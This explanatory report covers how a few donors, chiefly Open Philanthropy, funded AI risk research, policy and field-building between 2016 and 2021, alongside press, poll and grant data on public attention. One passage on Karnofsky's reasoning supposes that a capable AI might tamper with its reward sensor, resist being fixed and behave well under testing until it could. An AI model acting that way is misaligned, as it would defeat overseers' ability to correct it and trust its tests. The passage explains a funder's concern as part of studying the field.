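# Philanthropic funding of AI risk work between two peaks of public attention, 2016–2021

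## Who funded AI risk work, and what an attention trough is

AI risk work is research, training and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The study of AI's harms is broader and also covers biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. Technical AI safety, the part of AI risk work closest to computer science, is research on making AI systems behave as intended. AI governance is research and advice on the laws, institutions and policies that shape AI development. Donors also fund field-building, which aims to increase the number and skill of the people working on a problem.

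Public alarm about an AI catastrophe rose in 2014 and 2015, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk issued warnings. It rose again in 2023. The years from about 2016 to 2021 are the supposed attention trough, a period of little public or press interest in the subject. During those years, a small group of donors paid for most of the AI risk work done outside companies. Most of them belonged to or were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers.

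### The field in 2014–2015

The best contemporary account of the field comes from Open Philanthropy, which was then deciding whether to fund work in it. Its August 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organizations. Three were so new that the review could not give their budgets: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, and a Stanford study, just starting, that was meant to follow the effects of AI for a hundred years.

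That left two groups with a track record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 to build a "friendly" AI and later turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. FHI studied threats to humanity in general, so only part of that sum went to AI.

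Both groups worried about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too well. In Bostrom's stock example, an AI manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. It could do this without hating anyone or misunderstanding its instructions. MIRI approached the problem through mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. This work was at some distance from machine learning, then the fastest-advancing branch of AI, in which systems learn from data. Open Philanthropy observed that very few machine learning experts were working on these risks. It also thought that MIRI and FHI had paid little attention to deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for weapons or social control.

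The early money came from individuals. *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, names the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the field's key funders up to 2012. Thiel appears to have last given in 2015. A single gift of about $525,000 made up roughly two-fifths of what MIRI raised in 2013. Even before the big foundations arrived, AI risk work had high donor concentration, the usual term for the share of an organization's or a field's income that comes from its largest donor or donors.

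In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to FLI for regranting, which means passing one donor's money through another body that chooses the recipients. The gift was more than four times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI. It was an award, meaning a sum that a donor commits on one date. Recipients usually spend an award over several years, so a chart of awards can look quite different from a chart of spending in the same field. About 300 applicants asked FLI for a total of nearly $100 million. An application is weak evidence that the applicant cares about catastrophe, partly because FLI's call also invited proposals on legal liability for autonomous systems and on labour-market forecasting.

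### The main donors

Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI risk work. It investigates causes and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its review of AI risk first appeared as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), because Open Philanthropy was then a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists.

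Berger and Oehlsen, two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists worked on AI risk when they began in 2015. By their account, Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Since nobody knew which laws or techniques would help, it paid for academic research, new institutions and training for people.

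The MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded FLI, a nonprofit, with Tallinn and others in 2014, and he leads it. FLI was still a volunteer operation when Musk's money arrived. Besides making grants, it organized the 2015 and 2023 open letters on AI.

Tallinn gave to MIRI for years and co-founded CSER and FLI. These are three of the five organizations in the 2015 review. From 2017 he made grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over BERI's role in his grantmaking in 2019.

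The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 as one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool gifts from many donors and have a small committee choose the recipients. By 2020 it was shifting towards grants to individuals, while Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund kept making large grants to established organizations.

These people knew each other. Open Philanthropy's two scientific advisers on AI in 2015 were Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, was by then an analyst at GiveWell and later directed Open Philanthropy's programme on AI governance. Some overlap was probably unavoidable in a field this small, but it means that a grant from one of these donors is not much of an independent check on another's judgement.

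### Timeline, 2014–2023

The dates below come mainly from the *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. Hawking and Musk warn of the dangers of AI. FLI starts. |
| 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico and publishes an open letter on AI. Musk funds FLI's grants programme. Musk, Sam Altman and others start OpenAI. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a focus area. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley. |
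| 2017 | The Long-Term Future Fund opens. BERI begins to grant Tallinn's money. |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy starts an annual fellowship for AI researchers. |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy group, opens with Open Philanthropy's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes over from BERI as Tallinn's grantmaker. |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model. |
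| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. Tallinn's giving rises steeply. |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, which cryptocurrency fortunes paid for, enters the field and collapses in November. OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | FLI's open letter calls for a pause in AI development. The British government holds the first AI Safety Summit. |

Nothing in the middle rows of the wiki's chronology looks like a slump. The wiki labels 2013–2022 "Mainstreaming of AI safety", and its 2016 entry describes AI safety becoming even more mainstream, with an industry partnership and an inquiry by the Obama administration. This is decent evidence that the field was busy but almost no evidence of what newspaper readers thought, because people close to a field will list its launches and grants whether or not anyone else is watching.

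### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The idea that public concern comes in waves has a standard source. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to a domestic problem follows a regular cycle and does not track how bad the problem actually is. He divided the cycle into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
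2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event, or something else, makes the public suddenly aware of the problem, and people feel confident that society can solve it fairly soon.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People gradually see that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifice, partly because the arrangements behind the problem benefit many of them.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and others are bored. Usually another issue is just reaching stage two and draws attention to itself.
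5. **Post-problem.** The issue drifts into "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

The last stage differs from the first because governments set up agencies and programmes while interest is high, and Downs held that these almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for the War on Poverty and which kept operating after poverty had faded as a public issue.

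Downs worked from his own impressions, without data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by coding 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas they compared, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, so it did not fall back to its earlier level. This supports Downs, but the data cover only five decades, so the period before or after a peak is sometimes a single decade. Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs does not make clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government has responded. If it is after, the early enthusiasm has already produced agencies with staff and budgets, which do not close just because interest wanes.

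Gupta (2015) reviewed further studies that tested Downs's propositions. Critics have complained that Downs proposed too many stages, overlooked how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, and neglected the power of new institutions to sustain attention. The complaint about linked issues has some force for AI, since a story about facial recognition or automation might either draw attention away from catastrophe or lead readers to it.

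AI risk fits the cycle only loosely. Downs described problems that already hurt a minority, and nobody had suffered an AI catastrophe. His third stage is also hard to find, because hardly anyone had asked the public for a sacrifice. Open Philanthropy itself wrote in 2015 that advocating regulation would be premature. If interest did fall after 2015, it is more likely that people got bored and turned to other news than that they had realized what sacrifices a solution would require.

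It is unclear which stage of Downs's cycle 2016–2021 would belong to. Alarmed discovery may have come in 2014–2015, which would put the quiet years that followed in the post-problem stage. Or the warnings of Bostrom, Hawking and Musk may have reached mostly people who already followed technology, in which case everything before 2023 belongs to the pre-problem stage and there was no earlier surge of public attention to decline from. Downs expected a problem that has been through the cycle to keep a higher average level of attention than one still awaiting discovery, so comparing the years after 2015 with the years before 2014 is a way to tell the two apart.

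The organizations also differ in their backing. An act of Congress established the Office of Economic Opportunity, while the AI risk groups of 2015 were charities and university centres whose donors could let a grant lapse without any change in the law.

### Taylor's idea of abeyance

Downs says little about the people who stay with an issue after the public has left. The sociologist Verta Taylor studied them in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), which covers the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s. She described the movement as being in "abeyance", which Crossley (2022) defines as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself in a hostile political and cultural environment and provides continuity from one stage of mobilization to another.

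Taylor studied the National Woman's Party, which had 60,000 members in the last years of the campaign for the vote, about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom it counted only 200 as active. The press denounced feminism, and Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham's popular book *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex* (1947) called feminists severe neurotics. Yet party members played a crucial part in bringing about President Kennedy's commission on the status of women in 1961 and in adding sex to the ban on employment discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the original statement of purpose of the National Organization for Women, the main group of the revived movement, belonged to the National Woman's Party.

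Tight control may have held the party's core together, but it also drove members out. The leaders preferred a small elite to a mass membership, and the party lost members in 1947 and again in 1953 in fights over whether to expand. A letter that circulated in 1947 accused the party's leader, Alice Paul, of regarding her own circle as an elite and everyone else as common folk.

The parallel with AI risk work holds only in part. The Woman's Party shrank for decades, whereas new AI risk centres kept opening throughout the field's supposed trough. AI risk work also met with more indifference than hostility. And while the party relied on its members' lifelong commitment, AI risk researchers and policy analysts needed salaries, so keeping them together would have required funding.

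### What the evidence has to settle

Together, Downs and Taylor suggest an account of 2016–2021 in which public interest fell, a few donors kept a core of people working, and those people were still there when interest returned. This account is right only if attention was really low and donor money kept together people and organizations that would otherwise have dispersed. It also leaves out the disadvantages of depending on so few donors.

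The question about attention is the easiest of these to answer, because researchers can count articles, searches and survey answers. The main mistake to avoid is treating attention as a single quantity, since journalists, voters, officials and computer scientists may lose interest at different times. The "mainstreaming" described in the wiki could have happened among computer scientists in the same years that voters heard nothing about AI risk.

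The drawbacks are harder to see because many would be things that never happened, such as research that went undone because no donor liked the approach, or criticism that someone withheld for fear of losing a grant. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy funded many grantees who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the best ways to reduce them, and that it saw this as a strength. This is a funder's description of its own conduct, which can be checked against who received money and who did not. Taylor's history gives a reason to look closely, since the Woman's Party maintained its continuity but became narrow in doing so.

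Preservation is the hardest to measure of all, because it depends on what would have happened without the money. As an invented example, suppose that in 2021 donors were paying for 100 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time) of AI risk work. If 20 FTE of that work would have continued anyway, through other funding or at a university or company, the donors preserved 80 FTE, but if 80 would have continued, they preserved only 20. The grant records, staff lists and publication counts would be identical in both cases.

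A clean test of the funding's effect would need a second field that caused similar alarm in 2014–2015 and attracted similar people but found no donors. No such field exists, so every answer rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the funding. Researchers can narrow the range by looking at what happened to recipients when a donor pulled out, how many grantees could have joined the companies that were also hiring safety researchers, and what people say they would have done without a grant, although grantees have reasons to flatter their funders. All of this evidence is also limited because donors pick groups that look promising, and such groups are more likely to survive anyway.

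If the money did keep people at work, it would still be unclear whether keeping them mattered. Open Philanthropy raised this doubt about its own plans in 2015. It wrote that other people might do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, which would make the early efforts redundant or inefficient. It replied that a mature safety research effort might be needed years before advanced AI arrived, and that building one could take a long time. The value of what the donors preserved therefore depends partly on how fast newcomers in 2023 could have learned what people already in the field knew.

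## Measures of public attention, 2014–2023

Press coverage of AI can mean coverage of any kind of AI (from self-driving cars to chess programs), of the harms that AI already causes, or of AI catastrophe. Coverage of catastrophe is much smaller than the other two, and it is the only one that bears directly on the supposed trough. The three can move in different directions in the same year, so a trend in one is poor evidence about another.

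### The return of attention in 2023

The natural benchmark for judging whether attention was low in 2016–2021 is the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of existential risk from AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. In a University of Nottingham blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) followed these events through the British press and wrote that discussion of existential risk "explodes"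 that year.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzes 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, or from roughly 50 articles a month to 377.

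"Danger" here includes email fraud and cheating in exams. Two coders each classified 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it by type of danger. One coder put very broad or unspecified threats from AI at 13% of the earlier sentences and 28% of the later ones, and the other put them at 16% and 30.5%. This category is the study's closest measure of talk of catastrophe. If the sampled sentences are typical, such talk probably grew more than tenfold within a year, although the researchers found their articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages.

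Catastrophic risk drew only a minority of the attention during the 2023 boom. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles on AI, shows that articles about short-term risks increased greatly from January 2023, while articles about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most of the articles had no core argument about risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a later peak, an online panic over human extinction in September 2026.

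### AI in general and its present harms

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for specific hopes and fears. They divided the number of AI articles each year by the total number the newspaper published that year, so that growth in its output would not appear as growth in attention to AI.

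AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast's summary of the work for general readers on HackerNoon, reports that the share in 2016 was more than four times that of 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The series ends as the supposed trough begins, so it provides only a baseline.

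Ryazanov and colleagues review a 2022 study by Nguyen and Hekman that covers most of the missing years. The study uses 3,098 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. Each article had "AI", "A.I." or "artificial intelligence" at least twice in the text or once in the title or summary. The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, kept rising until it peaked in 2018, and then declined. Nguyen and Hekman took this pattern as a possible sign of a hype cycle.

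Ryazanov and colleagues treat this decline as an exception in a literature that mostly reports growth, but some of those studies could not have detected it. Brantner and Saurwein's study of Austrian media, for instance, ends in 2018, and about 40% of the mentions of AI it found over 28 years came from that year. The Covid-19 pandemic may have pushed AI out of the news in 2020, but it cannot explain a decline that began in 2019. Coverage of AI in general also had a peak in the middle of the supposed trough.

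Coverage of present harms grew too. Nguyen and Hekman searched the articles they collected for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, and such mentions became more common over the decade. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The four risks did not include catastrophe, so the 2018 peak and the decline after it do not show how coverage of extinction changed.

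### Coverage of catastrophe

Fast and Horvitz's closest category to catastrophe is "loss of control", the fear that humans will lose control of powerful AI systems. The share of AI articles containing this fear was more than three times as high in the last years of their series as in the 1980s. To check whether the trend was limited to one newspaper, they trained a classifier on the rated paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, where they found a similar trend.

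This is decent evidence that the alarm of 2014–2015 reached the public to some extent, but it rests on few mentions. The 30 years of *New York Times* coverage yielded 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of opinion pieces could change a year's result. Some of those mentions may also be mislabelled, because a single worker's vote was enough to apply a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

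A different count makes the first alarm look even smaller. For The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, two scholars searched the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* for articles from 1980 to 2023 that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After removing pieces about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent through 2015. It appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war for the first time in 2023, so it cannot have exceeded nuclear war in any year of the trough. The search is crude, since a warning like Hawking's about the end of the human race need not use either word. Even so, a major press alarm about AI in 2014–2015 should have left some trace in the count.

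Prominent warnings about AI continued after 2015. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology, running from 2014 to 2018, of the events through which famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs presented AI as an existential threat. The chronology does not measure how many readers noticed these warnings.

Nerlich's count of news articles is the main evidence against a trough in attention. On 8 June 2023 she searched Nexis, a news database, for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, with "a real uptick in interest from around 2017 onwards". The description attached to her graph puts the upturn after 2018. Whichever date is right, coverage of AI catastrophe was growing in years when it had supposedly fallen.

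The British articles she read included coverage of Musk calling AI a fundamental existential risk for civilization in 2017. In 2018 newspapers covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with contributors from FHI, CSER and OpenAI, and in 2020 they covered *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord. Some of the coverage that Nexis recorded was a response to the field's own publications, so press attention in these years is not fully independent of the work that donors were funding.

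### Whether the rise survives adjustment

Nerlich's figures are raw counts. She did not divide them by the number of articles about AI or by the size of the database, and both can change the result completely. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers in the database | 200 | 400 |
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Articles about AI catastrophe | 50 | 100 |
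| Catastrophe articles per newspaper | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe as a share of AI articles | 5% | 2.5% |

The raw count doubles, but the number per newspaper does not rise, and the share of AI coverage that discusses catastrophe halves. The number per newspaper is the better guide to how often the public encountered the idea, while the share shows how prominent it was in coverage of AI.

Nerlich gives no yearly figures, so nobody can calculate either ratio from her post. If the upturn came in 2017 or 2018, general growth in AI coverage could explain it, because articles about catastrophe would have increased even if their share stayed constant. That explanation is weaker if the upturn came after 2018, because Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets were by then publishing less about AI. A rise in the share of articles about catastrophe would then be quite plausible.

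The search phrase also makes the count hard to interpret. Philosophers used "existential risk" as a technical term before newspapers adopted it, and according to a January 2022 article that Nerlich quotes, "existential" had moved from personal angst to the fate of the planet. Her search would miss a 2014 article about machines ending the human race if it didn't use the phrase, but the same article written in 2019 probably would have used it. Part of the upturn may therefore reflect a change of vocabulary. The phrase also appears in articles about threats to a company or an industry. In addition, a good part of the 2,000 results must date from the first months of 2023, when the subject was widely covered.

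The number of articles on AI catastrophe probably rose after 2017, though their share of AI coverage could have risen or fallen. Nerlich's data show no sign of a fall. But the level was low. Even if all of the 2,000 articles had appeared after the start of 2017, that would be only about six a week across all the English-language news in Nexis. The British press published about 200 between 2007 and June 2023, or roughly one a month.

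### Polls and searches

Opinion polls measure public attention more directly than newspaper coverage does, but few repeat the same questions. Monmouth University interviewed 1,005 American adults by telephone in spring 2015 and asked another 805 many of the same questions in late January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter (Monmouth University, 2023).

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
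|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the term "artificial intelligence" | 70% | 91% |
| Has heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Has heard nothing about them | 35% | 13% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about this | 16% | 25% |

Sampling error would not easily explain the 11-point rise in worry. But two polls eight years apart do not show how worry changed in between. It might have dipped and recovered, or stayed flat until ChatGPT was released.

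Worry is also a poor measure of attention. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so many of the worried were probably reacting to the question or to films rather than to the news. How much people had heard is the better measure. In 2015, only about one American in eight had heard a lot about AI of any kind, even though Hawking, Musk and FLI's open letter had all been in the press within the previous year.

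There is less evidence from the years between the two peaks. Palmer (2019) reported in the *Daily Mail* on a HarrisX poll of 1,004 registered American voters, taken that April, in which 57% thought AI was a threat to the human race and 16% thought it was a very serious one. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The lower figure in 2023 is far more likely to reflect the different wording than a fall in fear of extinction, since people probably find it easier to call something a "threat" than to say they are concerned it will end humanity. The samples also differed.

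Other surveys recorded concerns about AI that did not necessarily include extinction. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found a widespread expectation that AI would have a significant impact on society. "Worrying" was one of four themes in how people felt about AI, but a respondent could be worried about jobs or privacy without ever having thought about extinction. In a 2022 survey included in the research group AI Impacts' list of American polls, 78% were concerned about malicious uses of AI, but they too may not have had extinction in mind.

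Search data are of limited help. Ryazanov and colleagues' Google Trends chart begins in October 2021 and shows interest in AI surging after ChatGPT's release. Google Trends scales a chart to its highest point, so including 2023 makes almost anything earlier look flat. Searches for "AI" in 2023 also came more often from people who wanted to try a chatbot than from people who were afraid of chatbots.

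### The kind of trough the data support

If public attention dipped between two peaks, catastrophe coverage should have been high in 2014–2015, fallen, and risen again in 2023. Only the 2023 rise is well established. Some journalists and Reddit users noticed the first alarm, but it barely showed in the count of "apocalypse" articles and reached few of the Americans Monmouth polled. No study cited here finds that catastrophe coverage fell after 2015, and Nerlich's count suggests that it rose.

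The data are consistent with public attention that stayed low, perhaps rising slowly, until it increased abruptly in 2023. In Downs's terms, this looks more like the pre-problem stage than the decline after a surge of public enthusiasm. Donors were funding a cause that most of the public had not yet taken up, rather than sustaining one in which the public had lost interest. For most of the period, newspapers mentioned the problem only occasionally, while AI itself and the harms it was already causing received more coverage than ever before.

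## Open Philanthropy's grant records

The American public barely noticed the alarm of 2014–2015, but it changed the mind of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy. He described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, from people close to MIRI. He found it fascinating but did not act on it, mainly because nobody with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that experts had strong objections they were not bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long critique with his best guess at the main objection, that future AI might work as a "tool" that people consult rather than as the "agent" MIRI imagined, which acts by itself.

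Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's ideas or worried about looking unserious, but had no particular objection to them. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, but when it came out, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed with its central worry about machines whose goals differ from ours. None of the critics he read used his argument about tools. After FLI's conference in early 2015, he concluded that no academic field specialized in these risks, so he could infer very little from the experts' silence.

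By then he had the opposite worry, that Musk's gift and the publicity might have brought in so many others that Open Philanthropy was no longer needed. Open Philanthropy spent 2015 investigating whether this was so, by co-funding FLI's grants programme and paying Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI and FLI, to map the field.

### The three criteria

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more work would help). In 2016 it said that AI risk did very well on importance and neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability.

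Open Philanthropy's case for the importance of AI risk depended on its estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. For example, AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of human labour. Using expected value, he multiplied the stakes by the 10% probability and thought they still exceeded those of anything Open Philanthropy had considered in American policy. Without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority.

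Karnofsky could point to a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. He put little weight on it because he thought the researchers had answered off the cuff and that people who take part in such surveys may be unusually excited about AI. He relied more on long technical discussions with Open Philanthropy's advisers Amodei and Steinhardt and a third young researcher, Chris Olah. He called all three close friends and did not consider them a representative sample. The estimate was a serious attempt to answer a hard question, but outsiders could not check it because most of the conversations behind it were not recorded.

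Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of AI risk work of similar size except Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. The few organizations devoted to the risks still had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky admitted that the well-funded AI companies might end up covering all the important questions, which would make the grants unnecessary.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away and working on it now could easily be futile. His view changed for two reasons. First, if there was a real chance of it arriving within 20 years, today's methods might still be in use when it did. Second, he had come to think that there were concrete problems to work on. One concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. A system that plays an Atari game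 can raise its score only by playing well, but a more capable system with access to the wider world might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to fix it. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a system could behave well until it was capable enough to do this.

Karnofsky argued that even if the research came to nothing, funding it would build the field by increasing the number of technically trained people who had thought about the risks, and that philanthropy was good at providing steady, long-term support. This argument is hard to refute because almost any grant that keeps a capable person in the field counts as a success. It also made the plan fairly robust to a loss of public interest.

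Open Philanthropy considered publicity risky. Karnofsky thought that efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to crude press coverage, which could provoke premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. The low level of coverage after 2015 therefore did not mean that Open Philanthropy's strategy was failing.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk, and 25 agreed. It sought out sceptics but met fewer than it expected. The conversations probably overstate the support among researchers, because several prominent people it suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who talked had spent little time on the question of AI risk.

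The plan was to fund technical research, independent policy analysis, fellowships or similar programmes to train people, and existing groups that could use money at once. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. He wrote that the bet for 2016 was mainly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

A named staff member, the grant investigator, looked into each proposal before Open Philanthropy recommended a grant. No panel of outside scientists voted on the proposals. Open Philanthropy designed the process to give a few people, including Karnofsky, major influence over which causes and grants it chose. Karnofsky compared this to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where the investments change when the leaders' view of the world changes. He called the approach "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

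Such a process is quick and can support unpopular ideas, but it does little to catch mistakes that the people involved share. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" in which his technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's views. An expert panel had chosen the FLI programme's grants, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had chosen them. Open Philanthropy's later grants relied more on its own staff and the advisers they consulted.

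Open Philanthropy published a short page for many of its grants. According to the page for a 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley, both Open Philanthropy's investigator, Nick Beckstead, and Berkeley staff reviewed the text. These pages are reliable on amounts and dates but less useful on a grant's weaknesses, because the recipient saw them before publication.

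### Awards from 2015 to 2021

Open Philanthropy also maintains a public database that lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) converted the amounts of the 107 grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015–2021.

The average annual amount can be calculated from Grilo's results because his fitted line passes through the average at the middle year, 2018. He predicted $105 million for 2025, or about $96 million without his allowance for inflation. Subtracting seven years of growth at $9.34 million a year gives about $31 million for 2018, and his prediction for 2030 gives the same figure. Open Philanthropy therefore awarded roughly $215 million over the seven years of data.

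Much of that money went out in a few very large grants. The largest of 2016 was the first CHAI grant, which Open Philanthropy made to launch the centre and help establish AI safety as an academic field. The largest of 2017 went to OpenAI. The largest of 2019 went to a new policy centre in Washington, and Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the figures. The same centre received the largest grant of 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, after a smaller one that Good Ventures dates to January of that year.

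| Date | Recipient | Award | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30.0 million | 3 years | $10.0 million |
| January 2019 | Georgetown centre | $55.0 million | 5 years | $11.0 million |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $12.0 million | 5 years | $2.4 million |
| January 2021 | Georgetown centre | $8.0 million | Not given | – |
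| August 2021 | Georgetown centre | $38.9 million | 3 years | $13.0 million |

The five largest awards in the table add up to $144 million, about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy awarded under this heading in seven years. If the database contains another award above $8 million, the top five's true share is slightly higher. The Georgetown centre alone received $102 million, nearly half of the total. Much of the $215 million recorded for AI risk did not go to laboratories and researchers working on technical safety.

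The rest, about $66 million, was divided among roughly a hundred grants averaging around $650,000. (Grilo does not give an end date for his list of 107, which may include some grants from early 2022.) He reported in a reply to a reader's comment that the logarithms of the grant sizes are consistent with a bell curve, though the sizes themselves do not follow one. In a distribution like that, most grants are small and a few very large ones account for most of the money, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical recipient got.

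The 2021 figures can be checked against a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), which resolved at $64.1 million. The three 2021 awards in the table total $58.9 million, or 92% of that, which leaves about $5 million for all other grants that year. The two sources roughly agree, but they are not independent, since Metaculus almost certainly took its figure from Open Philanthropy's own list. The question resolved in February 2022, so it would have missed any 2021 grants that Open Philanthropy published later, and the final total is probably higher.

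The 27 forecasters on Metaculus had a median guess of $50.3 million for Open Philanthropy's giving that year. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from $30.5 million to $95.6 million, a threefold range.

### Awards and spending

How much a research group can spend each year matters more to it than the date of an award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts the second CHAI grant at $11,955,246 over five years. A chart of awards shows this as about $12 million in 2021 and nothing afterwards, but spread evenly it is about $2.4 million a year from 2021 to 2025.

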